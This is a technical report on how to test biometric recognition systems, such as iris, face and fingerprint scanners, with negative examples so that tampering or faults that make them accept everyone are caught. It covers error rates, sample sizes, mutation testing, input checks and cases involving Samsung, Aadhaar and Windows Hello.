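# Testing that a biometric classifier still rejects invalid inputs

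## How a biometric system accepts or rejects a person

A biometric system recognises people by measuring physical or behavioural traits, such as their irises, fingerprints, faces, voices or gait. In many current systems a neural network makes the central decision, and its behaviour depends more on its weights, a large set of numbers adjusted during training, than on rules written by a programmer. The system must accept people who have enrolled, meaning that they registered a scan in advance, and reject everyone else. Each task needs its own test. In a rejection test, the tester submits inputs that the system should refuse and confirms that it refuses each one.

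*Hacking Neural Networks* (Kissner, 2019), a security tutorial, describes a hypothetical intruder with partial access to an iris scanner. The intruder cannot alter the scanner's program code but can alter the stored model, the file that holds the weights. Kissner finds this plausible because model files can be large, and organisations often store them separately from the code and may forget to protect them equally well. By altering the model, the intruder can change what the scanner decides. In the simplest case, an always-accept fault, the scanner grants access to every input, even a crude fake iris. The code would be unchanged, and enrolled staff would notice nothing because the door would still open for them.

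As a remedy, Kissner recommends periodic checks with negative examples, which are inputs that the system should reject: "Make sure that false inputs return a negative result." He advises against using genuine scans but doesn't say which false inputs to choose, how many to submit or how much repeated rejections would prove. Those questions are hard to answer without knowing which parts of the system can reject an input.

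### From scan to decision

ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for measuring the accuracy of biometric systems, divides a general system into subsystems for capture, signal processing, storage, comparison and decision. Real products merge some of these or leave some out, but an iris scan passes through roughly the same stages whoever built the scanner.

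First, a camera captures a digital image of the person's eye. The standard calls this image a biometric sample. Noise in the channel or compression may change the image slightly before it reaches the next component, according to ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2019), an earlier draft of the standard.

The next stage is the input-type check, which passes on images of the right kind and refuses the rest. According to Kissner, most modern systems start with such a check and usually keep it separate from the classifier. The standard has no stage by that name. Its nearest equivalents are segmentation, which locates the iris in the image, and quality control, which can require the person to be scanned again. The standard's term for when these steps produce nothing fit for comparison is "failure to acquire". The input-type check should refuse a photograph of a cat. If it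 does, the classifier never receives the photograph, so the refusal is not evidence about the classifier.

An image that passes goes on to feature extraction, which reduces it to the measurements that distinguish one person from another. For an iris, software first unrolls the ring around the pupil into a rectangle of fixed size. In the usual method, which Špetlík and Razumenić (2019) summarise in *Iris Verification with Convolutional Neural Network and Unit-Circle Layer*, filters that respond to texture then convert the rectangle into a "bitcode", a grid of ones and zeros. A second grid, the mask, marks where an eyelid or a reflection hides the iris. The extracted features take up far less space than the image. In an example from *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs* (Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar, 2020), a face image of 60 by 60 pixels takes up about 10.8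 kilobytes uncompressed, while the 512 features that a network derives from it can fit into 512 bytes.

The comparison stage computes a score from the features of the fresh scan and the template, which is the numerical representation the system stored when the person enrolled. For bitcodes, the score is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which the two grids differ, so a low score means a close match. Špetlík and Razumenić replaced both extraction and comparison with a single network. It takes two unrolled irises of 110 by 512 pixels, processes each with the same layers, and uses a further network to combine the results into one number. The researchers interpret this number as the probability that both images show the same iris, so a high number means a close match.

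In the last stage, the system compares the score with a threshold and accepts the person if the score is above it (or below it, if the score is a distance). The system needs a threshold because two scans of the same eye never match exactly. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's technical rules for login systems, attributes the differences to noise in the sensor and variation in how people present themselves to it. The threshold is a setting, often a single number stored outside the network, and someone who moves it far enough can make the system accept everyone without changing the network's weights.

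### Whom the system compares, and with what

The scanner described so far compares one scan with one template. This is called verification. The person claims an identity, perhaps by presenting a card, and the system tests the claim. On a phone that holds only its owner's template, looking at the camera counts as the claim. In identification, the person doesn't claim an identity, so the system searches many or all of the stored templates and produces a score for each. A door that unlocks after a face scan, without a card or keypad, is doing identification even if it displays only "access granted".

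A search offers more chances for error than a single comparison. Suppose one comparison between two different people's irises gives a false match once in 10,000 times, and comparisons are independent. Against a database of 1,000 people, a stranger would then match at least one template in about 9.5% of searches. ISO/IEC therefore define separate error rates for identification, which depend on the number of people enrolled as well as the threshold. A system that rejected a negative example with 50 people enrolled may accept it with 5,000.

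Systems also differ in what the network is trained to do. The naive design, in Kissner's account, is a network trained on two large sets of irises, one for "access" and one for "no access". Developers would have to retrain it for every new person. A related design, which Zhao and colleagues describe as the usual one in machine-learning authentication, gives each enrolled person their own classifier. Developers train it with that person's scans as the positive class and scans from some of the other users as the negative class. The classifier then takes a single scan and outputs accept or reject. It needs no template to compare with the scan, because the person's data has already shaped its weights.

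Špetlík and Razumenić built a general matcher, a network that estimates whether any two iris scans come from the same eye. Developers can train it once and then enrol a new person just by adding a reference to the database. Such a matcher is useful only if it works on people who weren't in its training data. To test this, the researchers trained the network on one public collection of iris scans and tried it on two others. Further training on each new collection made little difference in one case and improved the results by about 3 per cent in the other.

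Damage to one person's classifier exposes that person's account, while damage to a general matcher exposes everyone's. A general matcher also makes the template database a target, because anyone who can replace a template can choose whose eye the system accepts for a given name.

### Two kinds of error and one threshold

A positive example is an input that the system should accept, such as a fresh scan of an enrolled person under that person's own name. Negative examples include another person's scan and an image with no iris in it. In verification, the label depends on both the scan and the claimed identity, so the same image of Anna's eye is a positive example against Anna's template and a negative example against Boris's. Negative examples of this kind are very easy to produce, because each scan can be paired with many other people's templates. Špetlík and Razumenić drew 20,702 matching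 pairs and 2,969,533 non-matching pairs from CASIA v4, a test collection of a few thousand images.

The false accept rate is the share of impostor attempts that the system accepts, and the false reject rate is the share of genuine attempts that it refuses. Zhao and colleagues, like many machine-learning researchers, call the first of these the false positive rate. Standards writers now prefer "mated" for two samples from the same body and "non-mated" for samples from different people, because "genuine" and "impostor" suggest something about a person's intentions. The names of the errors can also mislead, because a false match sometimes leads to a rejection. Biometric Update, a trade publication, gives the example of a person who truthfully says that they have never registered in a database and is turned away because of a false match. The rates in this report concern the more familiar claim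 that a person is enrolled.

An invented example shows how the threshold links the two rates. Five enrolled people and five impostors each make one attempt, and the system scores each attempt between 0 and 1.

| Attempt | Score | Decision at threshold 0.50 | Decision at threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine 1 | 0.97 | accept | accept |
| Genuine 2 | 0.93 | accept | accept |
| Genuine 3 | 0.88 | accept | accept |
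| Genuine 4 | 0.74 | accept | **reject (error)** |
| Genuine 5 | 0.46 | **reject (error)** | **reject (error)** |
| Impostor 1 | 0.68 | **accept (error)** | reject |
| Impostor 2 | 0.57 | **accept (error)** | reject |
| Impostor 3 | 0.29 | reject | reject |
| Impostor 4 | 0.11 | reject | reject |
| Impostor 5 | 0.04 | reject | reject |
| False accept rate | | 2 of 5 = 40% | 0 of 5 = 0% |
| False reject rate | | 1 of 5 = 20% | 2 of 5 = 40% |

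Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 removes both false accepts but adds one false reject. At 0.60 both rates would be 20%. Engineers call this the equal error rate and often quote it as a one-number summary. No threshold brings both rates to zero here, because some impostors scored higher than the fifth enrolled person. Only a better network or a better camera could separate the groups. At a threshold of 0 the false reject rate would be 0% and the false accept rate 100%, so neither rate means much without the other, measured at the same threshold. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body, certifies biometric login products. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) require laboratories to use the same fixed threshold for both rates.

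NIST explain that operators usually set the threshold to keep false matches rare, even though this inconveniences more rightful users, because a person wrongly refused can try again or log in another way. Their guidelines require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group, and recommend a false non-match rate below 5%. For phones, Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* lists a false accept rate of 1 in 50,000 and a false reject rate of 10%. The limit on wrongly refusing the rightful user is therefore 500 times the limit on accepting a stranger in NIST's guidelines, and the corresponding ratio in Android's figures is 5,000.

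### Comparisons and transactions

NIST's "false match rate" is the rate of errors per comparison of one scan against one template, whereas ISO/IEC define the false accept and false reject rates per transaction. A transaction covers everything between a person's claim and the system's final answer. The FIDO Alliance makes the same distinction. An attempt leads to a comparison, and a transaction ends in accept or reject. One transaction may contain several attempts, for instance when a finger is wet or the light is poor.

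The two measures can differ widely. Suppose a system has a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and a false non-match rate of 5%, allows three attempts per transaction, and accepts at the first match. If attempts were independent, the false accept rate would be about 3 in 10,000 and the false reject rate about 1 in 8,000. The second figure is too low because failures cluster. A person whose drooping eyelid spoils one scan will probably spoil the next two. Attempts can also add up across transactions. NIST permits up to 50 consecutive failed attempts before the system must disable biometric login, or 100 if the system also detects presentation attacks (photographs, masks and other artefacts shown to the sensor). Fifty independent attempts at 1 in 10,000 would give an impostor about a 0.5% chance of being accepted.

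A tester who reports that a scanner refused 200 negative examples has to say whether these were 200 comparisons or 200 full transactions, and what the impostors did. The standard rates assume that impostors make very little effort. FIDO's false accept rate covers only "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own eye or finger, and the FIDO Alliance states that the rate gives no information about dedicated attacks. The ISO/IEC standard excludes deliberate subversion from its scope.

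FIDO's formulas also count failures to acquire only in the false reject rate. If every attempt in a genuine transaction fails at that stage, the laboratory counts a false reject. It computes the false accept rate afterwards by comparing stored scans from one person with the templates of others, so every input is a usable scan of a real person. A certified false accept rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore measures how often one person's scan passes for another's, not how the classifier would handle a blank image or a picture of a cat.

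## Why tests with accepted inputs alone miss tampering

Suppose someone replaced a scanner's network with code that returns "accept" whatever the camera captures. Every enrolled person would still get in, so the replacement would pass any test made up only of positive examples, however large, despite a false accept rate of 100%. Code that always returns "reject" would pass any test made up only of negative examples, despite a false reject rate of 100%. Positive examples can reveal only false rejects and negative examples only false accepts, so a tester needs both to measure both rates.

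Including both genuine and impostor attempts doesn't help if the tester pools the results. Suppose a test has 990 genuine attempts and 10 impostor attempts. A healthy scanner that refuses 2% of genuine attempts and every impostor makes about 980 correct decisions, while a program that always accepts makes 990. The program has higher overall accuracy because the test contains so few impostors.

Daily use has the same imbalance. Most people who approach an office scanner work there, so ordinary traffic mostly tests the scanner with inputs it should accept. If it rejected everyone, staff would report it within minutes, but they would not notice if it accepted everyone, as in Kissner's example.

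### A broken scanner with a better score

Suppose a tester checks a scanner with 200 genuine attempts, and the scanner's normal false reject rate is 2%. A working scanner will reject about four of them. A scanner with a fault that makes it accept every input will reject none, so it will look better on this test than the working one.

If faults are rare, a tester who treats a perfect score as a warning will get mostly false alarms. If attempts are independent, a healthy scanner accepts all 200 with probability 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, so a tester who ran the test every week would see a perfect score from a healthy scanner about once a year. Faults may be much rarer than that. Suppose one scanner in 10,000 has an always-accept fault, and someone tests all 10,000. The faulty scanner gets a perfect score, but so do about 176 healthy ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 perfect scores would come from a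 fault. In practice the evidence is probably weaker still, because refusals cluster in a few people whose eyes are hard to scan, and a perfect score is more likely on days when those people are absent.

Subtler alterations are even harder to detect this way. If someone lowers the threshold so that the false reject rate falls from 2% to 1%, the tester should expect two refusals in 200 attempts instead of four, but an unaltered scanner produces two or fewer about 24% of the time.

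Positive examples still belong in the test because they catch a classifier that rejects everything. A scanner with a disconnected camera would refuse every impostor, so it would pass a test made only of negative examples. Only a genuine attempt would show that it refuses everyone else too.

### Two reported cases

In October 2019, Samsung's Galaxy S10 phone had something close to an always-accept fault without any tampering. Segarra (2019), in *Samsung Galaxy S10s With Screen Protectors Can Be Unlocked by Anyone*, reported that any fingerprint would unlock an S10 or S10+ with a screen protector. Samsung's *Statement on Fingerprint Recognition Issue* (2019) describes the fault more narrowly and attributes it to ultrasonic sensors that mistook three-dimensional patterns on certain silicone covers for users' fingerprints. It also lists the Note10 models as affected.

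Samsung told owners who used such covers to remove them, delete their stored fingerprints and register again. This suggests that some templates contained the pattern of the cover as well as the ridges of a finger, although Samsung didn't say so directly in its statement. A phone with such a template could accept the cover's pattern no matter who touched it. The owner's finger would still unlock the phone, so the owner's attempts wouldn't reveal the fault. One attempt by somebody else would reveal it if the cover was on. Without the cover, the phone might have rejected that person and passed the test.

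Users found the problem, according to AppleInsider's *Samsung issues patch for Galaxy S10 fingerprint sensor problem*, and Samsung then released a software update for the S10 and the Note 10. The FIDO Alliance's current certification rules require the laboratory to make sure that any protective covers the developer allows don't impair the biometric component. The laboratory can do this mainly by theoretical analysis, and has to run tests only if the analysis is inconclusive.

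A case from India involves deliberate alteration of enrolment software, though the authority responsible denies that the alteration had the reported consequences. Aadhaar, India's national identity system, holds the biometrics of more than a billion people. Private agencies enrolled many of them using software on their own computers, and each operator had to log in with a fingerprint or iris scan. HuffPost India's *UIDAI's Aadhaar Software Hacked, ID Database Compromised, Experts Confirm* (2018) reported that an altered version of this software was in widespread use. The outlet gave the altered version to five analysts and reported that its main effects were to skip the operator's biometric login, disable a check on the computer's location, and make iris recognition more lenient, so that a photograph of a registered operator could pass more easily. HuffPost India couldn't establish how many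 enrolment centres used it. Scroll.in's *How secure is Aadhaar* describes an earlier case, based on a police account, in which a gang altered the enrolment software to avoid the biometric login.

None of these changes would have shown up in a test with legitimate operators, who could still use the software. The change to iris recognition would even have improved the result, because HuffPost India's analysts found that it slightly reduced the recognition failure rate. Operators also had little reason to complain, because the altered software let one operator log in to several machines at once, which lowered the cost of each enrolment.

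The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, called the report's claims "baseless" in its *Press Statement* (2018) and argued that checks on its own servers would stop any improper enrolment. Before issuing a number, the servers compare the applicant's ten fingerprints and both irises with those of every existing holder. They also check the operator's biometrics, and refuse the enrolment if any check fails. UIDAI had dismissed similar reports four months earlier. Biometric Update's *Conflicting accounts of possible Aadhaar breach as UIDAI extends Virtual ID deadline* records that HuffPost India stood by its story, but also notes that the original report alleged no specific incident of fraud.

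UIDAI's first check would catch a person who tried to enrol twice, but not an unauthorised operator who enrolled somebody new. To stop that operator, the authority relies on its separate check of the operator. Neither HuffPost India's report nor UIDAI's statement describes a trial of that check with enrolments from altered software. Such a trial would test whether the servers reject those enrolments. Its result would matter more than that of a test of the software on an operator's computer, because the servers could still refuse the enrolment even if the software failed its test.

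### How many negative examples a tester needs

The number of negative examples a tester needs depends on how much the alteration lets in. Let q be the chance that the altered system accepts a negative example drawn at random from the tester's supply. The system refuses one such example with probability 1 − q. If the examples are independent, it refuses all n of them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and the tester then notices nothing. The chance of detection, meaning at least one false accept, is therefore

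1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Share of negative examples the altered system accepts (q) | Examples needed for a 95% chance of detection | Chance of detection with 30 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 5 | more than 99.9% |
| 10% | 29 | 96% |
| 1% | 299 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 0.3% |

The first row is an always-accept fault, which a single negative example exposes. Thirty examples are enough to detect any alteration that accepts at least a tenth of the tester's negative examples. Each tenfold drop in that fraction, q, requires about ten times as many examples.

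The value of q depends on the tester's negative examples as well as on the alteration. For an affected Samsung phone, q may have been close to zero for strangers' fingers on bare glass and close to one for the same fingers on the cover. Thousands of attempts on bare glass would then have been less likely to reveal the fault than one attempt on the cover. An attacker can also aim for a very small q, for example with a backdoor that admits only one chosen person. No practical number of random examples is then likely to reveal the backdoor.

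### Certifying a low false accept rate

A laboratory that certifies a new product uses the same arithmetic for a different purpose, to show that the product's false accept rate is below some limit p. The simplest design is a zero-failure test, in which the product passes only if it rejects every impostor. Engineers have long used such tests for mechanical and electrical products.

To find the number of attempts, N, the laboratory considers a product whose false accept rate is exactly p. That product would refuse N independent impostor attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The laboratory wants this to happen rarely, with probability 1 − c, where c is the confidence level. It therefore sets

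(1 − p)ᴺ = 1 − c.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives N ln(1 − p) = ln(1 − c), and so

N = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

For a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000 and 95% confidence, N is 29,956 after rounding up. The rule of three approximates N as 3/p, or 30,000, because the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. NIST used to require a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. By tightening it to 1 in 10,000, NIST raised the size of a zero-failure test from about 3,000 comparisons to about 30,000.

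The 95% describes the test procedure. A product exactly at the limit would pass in 5% of tests, and a worse product less often. The chance that a passing product meets the limit also depends on how likely it was to meet the limit before the test, so it may not be 95%.

A test that allows no false accepts can fail a good product. A product with a false accept rate of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the maximum allowed, would fail the 29,956-attempt test about 26% of the time. Allowing one false accept at the same confidence would require about 47,400 attempts, and the same product would pass that longer test about 92% of the time.

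*Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Houliston and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to software that estimates customers' ages at self-checkout tills. Its labels are the reverse of those in the biometric literature. A "positive" is a customer under 18, whom the software must stop, and a "negative" is an adult who should be able to pay without a check. The paper's positive samples therefore correspond to negative examples in a test of an iris scanner.

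The researchers set the software's age threshold just high enough to stop every under-age face in the test set, then measured how many adults it let through. They compared two networks, CORAL-CNN and OR-CNN, on a public collection of photographs. With only 60 under-age faces in the test, OR-CNN did better, letting through 51% of adults aged 18 to 49, against 40% for CORAL-CNN. With 1,550 under-age faces, OR-CNN let through only 5%, against 34% for CORAL-CNN. These figures come from one training run of each network, but the ranking also reversed in the other two runs. It probably reversed because OR-CNN makes more very large errors, which are too rare to show up among 60 faces. A biometric test with only a few dozen impostors could miss such errors too.

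Ivrissimtzis and colleagues treat the formula as a rule of thumb, because it assumes that every sample is equally likely to cause a failure. In practice, a 17-year-old is much more likely to pass for an adult than a 12-year-old. The researchers also warn that choosing the threshold after seeing the results can make a system look more reliable than it is.

A single labelling mistake can do even more damage. In another of their examples, groups of about 30 people guessed the ages of children and teenagers from photographs. The average guess for one subject, recorded as six years old, was almost 43. The researchers concluded that the record was wrong. If they had kept it, a zero-failure test would have required a threshold of 43 instead of 29. A biometric test set has the same weakness if somebody files an enrolled person's scan under a stranger's name. The system would correctly recognise the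 person, but the tester would record a false accept.

### Comparisons that share people

Finding 30,000 impostors is expensive, so laboratories compare each volunteer with all the others. The FIDO Alliance requires 245 test subjects, who form 29,890 different pairs, to certify a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000. For the less demanding limit of 1%, it requires 25 subjects, who form 300 pairs. These totals are very close to the 29,956 and 299 comparisons that the zero-failure formula requires for 95% confidence.

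But the formula assumes independent attempts, and these pairs are not independent because each subject appears in 244 of them. One person with an unusually blurred template that resembles many other people's eyes may cause many false accepts. If the laboratory happens not to recruit anyone like that, it may see none.

Suppose 1 template in 200 is so indistinct that 2% of strangers match it, and all other templates never produce a false accept. The overall false accept rate is then 1 in 10,000. If a laboratory tests 30,000 templates, each with a different stranger, it has about a 5% chance of seeing no false accepts, as the formula predicts. If it instead makes 30,000 comparisons by testing 300 strangers against each of 100 templates, that chance rises to at least 61%, because it has sampled only 100 templates and there is a 61% chance that none of them is indistinct.

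To get 30,000 independent comparisons, a laboratory would need 60,000 people, each used once. Reusing people across comparisons is a reasonable compromise. It doesn't bias the estimated rate, but it makes the estimate less certain than the same number of independent comparisons would. Špetlík and Razumenić drew almost three million non-matching pairs from a few thousand images, so those pairs provide much less evidence than three million strangers would. FIDO's rules also let a laboratory count a person's two eyes, or up to four fingers, as separate test subjects, which could further reduce the number of different people.

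Dependence between scans matters much less when testing for gross faults. A scanner that accepts everything will accept the first stranger, so it makes no difference whether the next 29 scans come from the same person.

### False alarms from a healthy scanner

A tester looking for an alteration with q = 0.001 needs 2,995 negative examples for a 95% chance of detection. But an unaltered scanner with a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000 will also accept at least one of 2,995 new impostors in about 26% of tests. Someone who ran the test every week and investigated whenever it produced a false accept would investigate an unaltered scanner 13 or 14 times a year, and would probably soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

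The tester could wait for three false accepts before raising the alarm. That would cut false alarms to about 0.4% of tests, but the chance of detecting the alteration would drop from 95% to about 58%. The tester would need more examples to bring that chance back to 95%.

A better remedy is to reuse a fixed set of negative examples instead of drawing new ones for each test. The tester runs the set once through the approved system and records every score and decision, then submits the same stored images in later tests and compares the results with the record. A neural network in normal operation gives the same output for the same input, apart from small rounding differences between machines, so chance has almost no effect on the comparison. If the approved system wrongly accepted an image, the tester can remove that image from the set or expect it to be accepted again.

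Testers can also use recorded scores to detect changes that haven't yet altered a decision. Suppose the approved system gave a stranger's scan a score of 0.31, the threshold is 0.80, and the same scan now scores 0.62. The system still rejects it, so a tester who looked only at decisions would miss the higher score, which shows that something between the image and the comparison has changed. An alteration that wrongly admits one stranger in a thousand may shift the scores of many more, so comparing scores for a few dozen images could expose a change that would take thousands of images to find from decisions alone.

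Changing the classifier's threshold leaves every score unchanged and alters decisions only for images that score between the old and new thresholds. The test set should therefore include some negative examples that the approved system only narrowly rejected.

Testing with stored images bypasses the camera, so it would miss a fault like Samsung's, which arose at the surface of the sensor. Running the same 30 images a hundred times gives a hundred chances to notice when a change happened, but every run will miss an alteration that doesn't affect those images. New examples add coverage over time, so a tester might use a fixed set for routine checks and occasionally have new strangers try the camera.

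### Planting faults to grade the tests

When a scanner passes every check, a tester cannot tell from the results whether the scanner is sound or the checks are poor. Software engineers address this problem with mutation testing. They make faulty copies of a program, called mutants, each with a known fault, and run the same tests on all of them. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. Each mutant that passes every test points to a gap in the tests.

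For a biometric scanner, the tester would plant the faults in an isolated copy, never in the live scanner. The table below shows an invented example with four mutants and three sets of tests. All three sets include 200 genuine attempts. The second adds 30 strangers, each claiming to be an enrolled person, and the third also adds 30 enrolled people who claim someone else's name.

| Planted fault | Genuine attempts only | With 30 strangers added | With 30 enrolled people under wrong names also added |
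|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone | caught | caught | caught |
| Accepts everyone | missed | caught | caught |
| Ignores the claimed name and accepts anyone enrolled | missed | missed | caught |
| Accepts 1 impostor in 100 | missed | caught 26% of the time | caught 45% of the time |

Genuine attempts detect only one of the four mutants. Adding strangers reveals the always-accept fault, but no number of strangers would reveal the third mutant, because it correctly rejects people who have never enrolled. Testing an enrolled colleague under the wrong name reveals it immediately. Detecting the fourth mutant requires more negative examples, about 299 for a 95% chance of detection, or a fixed set with recorded scores.

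Some mutants don't belong in the score because they make the same decisions as the original classifier. A large network contains millions of weights, and a slight change to one of them may not change any decision. No rejection test could catch such a mutant, and there is no security reason to catch it. The tester learns more from faults that change whom the scanner lets in.

A good mutation score applies only to faults like the planted ones. If every mutant were as obvious as one that accepts everyone, a test with a single impostor would catch them all and earn a perfect score. That same test would rarely catch an alteration that admits one impostor in a thousand. Testers should report the list of planted faults with the score, including the smallest change the tests reliably caught.

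## Checking the type of input before classification

The input-type check can consist of several programs that together keep invalid inputs, such as a photograph of a cat, from reaching the classifier. Each program has a narrow job, and any of them can fail while the others keep working. The table lists them in a typical order, although products merge some, skip others or run them in parallel.

| Check | Input | Output | What it stops | What still gets through |
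|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format, dimensions and value range | a file or block of bytes | a grid of pixels, or an error | damaged files, images of the wrong size or type | any picture saved in the right format |
| Detection and segmentation | the grid of pixels | the position of the face, iris or finger, or "none found" | cats, blank images, an empty corridor | blurred faces, printed faces |
| Image quality | the located region | a score or a list of defects | dark, blurred or partly hidden images | sharp images of strangers, sharp copies of photographs |
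| Presentation attack detection | the image, sometimes with depth, infrared or several frames | a score for how likely an artefact is | many photographs, screens and masks | strangers showing their own face, unfamiliar artefacts |
| Evidence of origin | the data and proof of which device sent it | trusted or untrusted | data from an unapproved device | anything held in front of an approved camera |

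A stranger's live, sharp, well-lit iris passes all five checks, as it should. Only the classifier can refuse it.

### Format, dimensions and value range

The checks that need the least computation involve only how the data is stored. Aware's *Error Codes*, a manual page for its biometric software, lists separate codes for images that the software cannot parse, raw images with the wrong number of bytes, images that are neither 8-bit greyscale nor 24-bit colour, and images that are too small or too big.

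The range of the pixel values matters because training shapes a network's behaviour only for the values used in training. Pixel values normally run from 0 to 255, and software divides them by 255 so that the network receives numbers between 0 and 1. Kissner explains that the output is undefined for numbers outside that range and may be very large. He considers out-of-range values a poor way to defeat a scanner but sees no reason not to check for them.

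An innocent mistake could have the same effect. A camera that records 16 bits per colour channel produces values up to 65,535, and software that divides these by 255 would give the network numbers as high as 257. The current standard for face image quality, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5* (2025), has a procedure for converting such images to 8 bits. A range check would catch this mistake, but it would not catch software that divides by 255 twice. The brightest pixel would then have a value of about 0.004 and the image would be almost black, but every value would still be between 0 and 1.

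These checks don't test what the image shows, so a picture of a cat cropped to the size that Špetlík and Razumenić's network expects would pass them.

### Finding the face or iris

A detector searches the image for the right body part. Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition*, describe the usual arrangement for faces, in which the detector draws boxes around regions that probably contain a face and a separate network compares the contents of each box with the enrolled people. In *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)*, which sets the rules for software that developers submit to NIST's tests, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2023) ask for iris output that gives the centre of the iris's outer edge and the radii of the iris and pupil.

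If a detector misses a real face, the system refuses someone it should have considered, which is inconvenient but safe. Detecting a face where there isn't one is more serious because, according to Deng and colleagues, the recognition network will match the contents of the box to one of the people it can recognize unless a later step, usually a threshold, prevents this.

A detector can also correctly find a face and still pass an unusable image. Its confidence score measures whether a face is present, and an image can show that without containing enough information to identify the person. Training makes this more likely, because developers typically train detectors on blurred, dark and partly hidden faces as well as clear ones, but train recognition networks on recognisable faces, since nobody could correctly label the others. A good detector will therefore pass some images that the recognition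 network has never learned to handle.

Two faces in one image cause a different problem. When software makes a template for every person it finds, NIST compares all the templates and keeps the highest score. A door using this rule would open for a stranger whenever an enrolled colleague was in the background. The 2025 standard includes a check that only one face is present, and *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)* (Yang, 2025) lists the number of faces among the properties that NIST tests software for.

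### Image quality

Quality software checks whether the located region is good enough to compare. For faces, ISO/IEC separate properties of the capture, such as exposure, sharpness and compression, from those of the person's presentation, such as closed eyes, a turned head or a covered face. The iris standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 6* (2015), includes the usable area of the iris, its contrast with the pupil and the white of the eye, and sharpness.

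The software can report one overall score or a measurement for each defect. A low score can trigger another scan, while a list of defects can show the person what to change. Busch's *Face Image Quality Assessment* describes OFIQ, a free, open-source program that produces both for faces and is the reference implementation of the 2025 standard.

Quality software can reject a good image, which causes delays, or accept a bad one, which causes recognition errors later. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* measures how well such software predicts those errors. NIST sets the match threshold so that 15 accurate face recognition algorithms wrongly refuse 1% of genuine pairs, discards the 1% of images with the lowest quality scores, and recalculates the error rate. If the scores were perfect, the discarded images would be the ones that caused the errors, and the rate would drop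 to zero. In practice, some images that cause errors receive good scores. Yang found that algorithms did worse on pictures from kiosks, where pose, lighting and background vary more, than on airport arrival photographs. Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions* reported in September 2025 that the software was improving only gradually, and that some of the best had been submitted to NIST several years earlier.

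NIST's test measures only false rejects. According to Grother (2021), in *NIST Quality Evaluations*, false accepts have a different main cause. Some come from defects such as overexposure, but most occur because two people look alike, which happens even in excellent images. *Nine Years of Pediatric Iris Recognition* (2025) found a similar pattern in children's irises. In 138,190 comparisons between different people, one matcher wrongly accepted 85 pairs and another 97, and image quality did not correlate significantly with these errors. A strict quality check would not have prevented them. It can keep unusable images away from the classifier, but the classifier must still distinguish between clear images of different people's irises.

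### Detecting photographs and masks

A printed photograph of an enrolled person can contain a sharp, well-lit face, so it may pass every check described so far. It may also match the template, because it shows the right person. Presentation attack detection checks for signs that the camera is capturing an artefact rather than a live person. Some software checks an ordinary image for traces of paper, a screen or a mask. Other systems use depth or infrared sensors, or check for movement such as blinking. The result is usually a score with its own threshold, so this check can also produce false accepts and false rejects.

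How well these detectors work depends heavily on the kind of artefact. In 2023 NIST published a test of software that works from ordinary images. Identity Week's *Two NIST studies evaluate face recognition software* reports that developers submitted 82 algorithms, which had to recognise nine types of attack. Some developers' algorithms could catch two or three types, but "none caught them all", said Mei Ngan, a NIST researcher. Biometric Update's *NIST unmasks results of presentation attack detection and image defect software testing* quotes Ngan as saying that four of the best algorithms for detecting impersonation did better together than any of them did alone.

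Newer software may well do better, but a detector trained on known artefacts can still miss a new one. Many of these detectors are neural networks, so an attacker could tamper with them as well as with the classifier.

### Evidence that the data came from the sensor

In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's output with other data, so the camera itself captures nothing unusual. Detecting the attack requires evidence of where the data came from. For example, the sensor can sign each image with a secret key, and the receiving software can reject any image without a valid signature. The signature must also cover something new each time, such as a random number sent by the receiver, so that an attacker can't resend an old signed image.

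Another approach is to protect the whole path from sensor to decision. On Android, this path counts as secure if an attacker who has taken over the kernel, the core of the operating system, still can't read raw biometric data or insert synthetic data to influence the result. Android requires a secure path for its two stronger classes of biometric unlocking but not for the weakest.

Microsoft's *KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466* (2021) describes a flaw in Windows Hello, the company's system for logging in by face or fingerprint. An attacker could log in as an enrolled user by replaying an infrared image of that user's face through a device that imitated a genuine camera. The attacker needed the image, custom hardware and physical possession of the computer. The classifier correctly matched the image to the enrolled user's template, so testing it with thousands of strangers' faces might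 not have revealed the flaw.

Microsoft released a fix on 13 July 2021 that restricts face login to trusted cameras. People who had already enrolled had to enter their PIN once after the update. For anyone who enrols later, Windows automatically trusts the camera used for enrolment, so the protection depends on that camera being genuine. Users can also block all external cameras from face login. Another feature, Enhanced Sign-in Security, also protects against the flaw, but it must be turned on and needs special hardware and software from the computer's manufacturer.

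The problem may extend beyond Windows. In TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes serious Windows Hello security flaw*, a researcher at CyberArk, the security company that reported the flaw, warns that any login system that accepts third-party plug-in cameras could be vulnerable without proper protection.

### When a check gives no answer

A detector may crash, run out of time or return no region. The system fails closed if it then refuses the input, and fails open if it lets the input continue.

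Suppose a detector has half a second to find an iris and misses the deadline. A system that fails closed would treat the scan as a failure to acquire and ask the person to try again. Programming mistakes could make it fail open instead. The software might go ahead because no check has rejected the image, pass the whole uncropped image to the classifier, or reuse the previous person's result. Failing open can also be deliberate, because staff complain when a slow detector keeps them out but not when the system skips the check.

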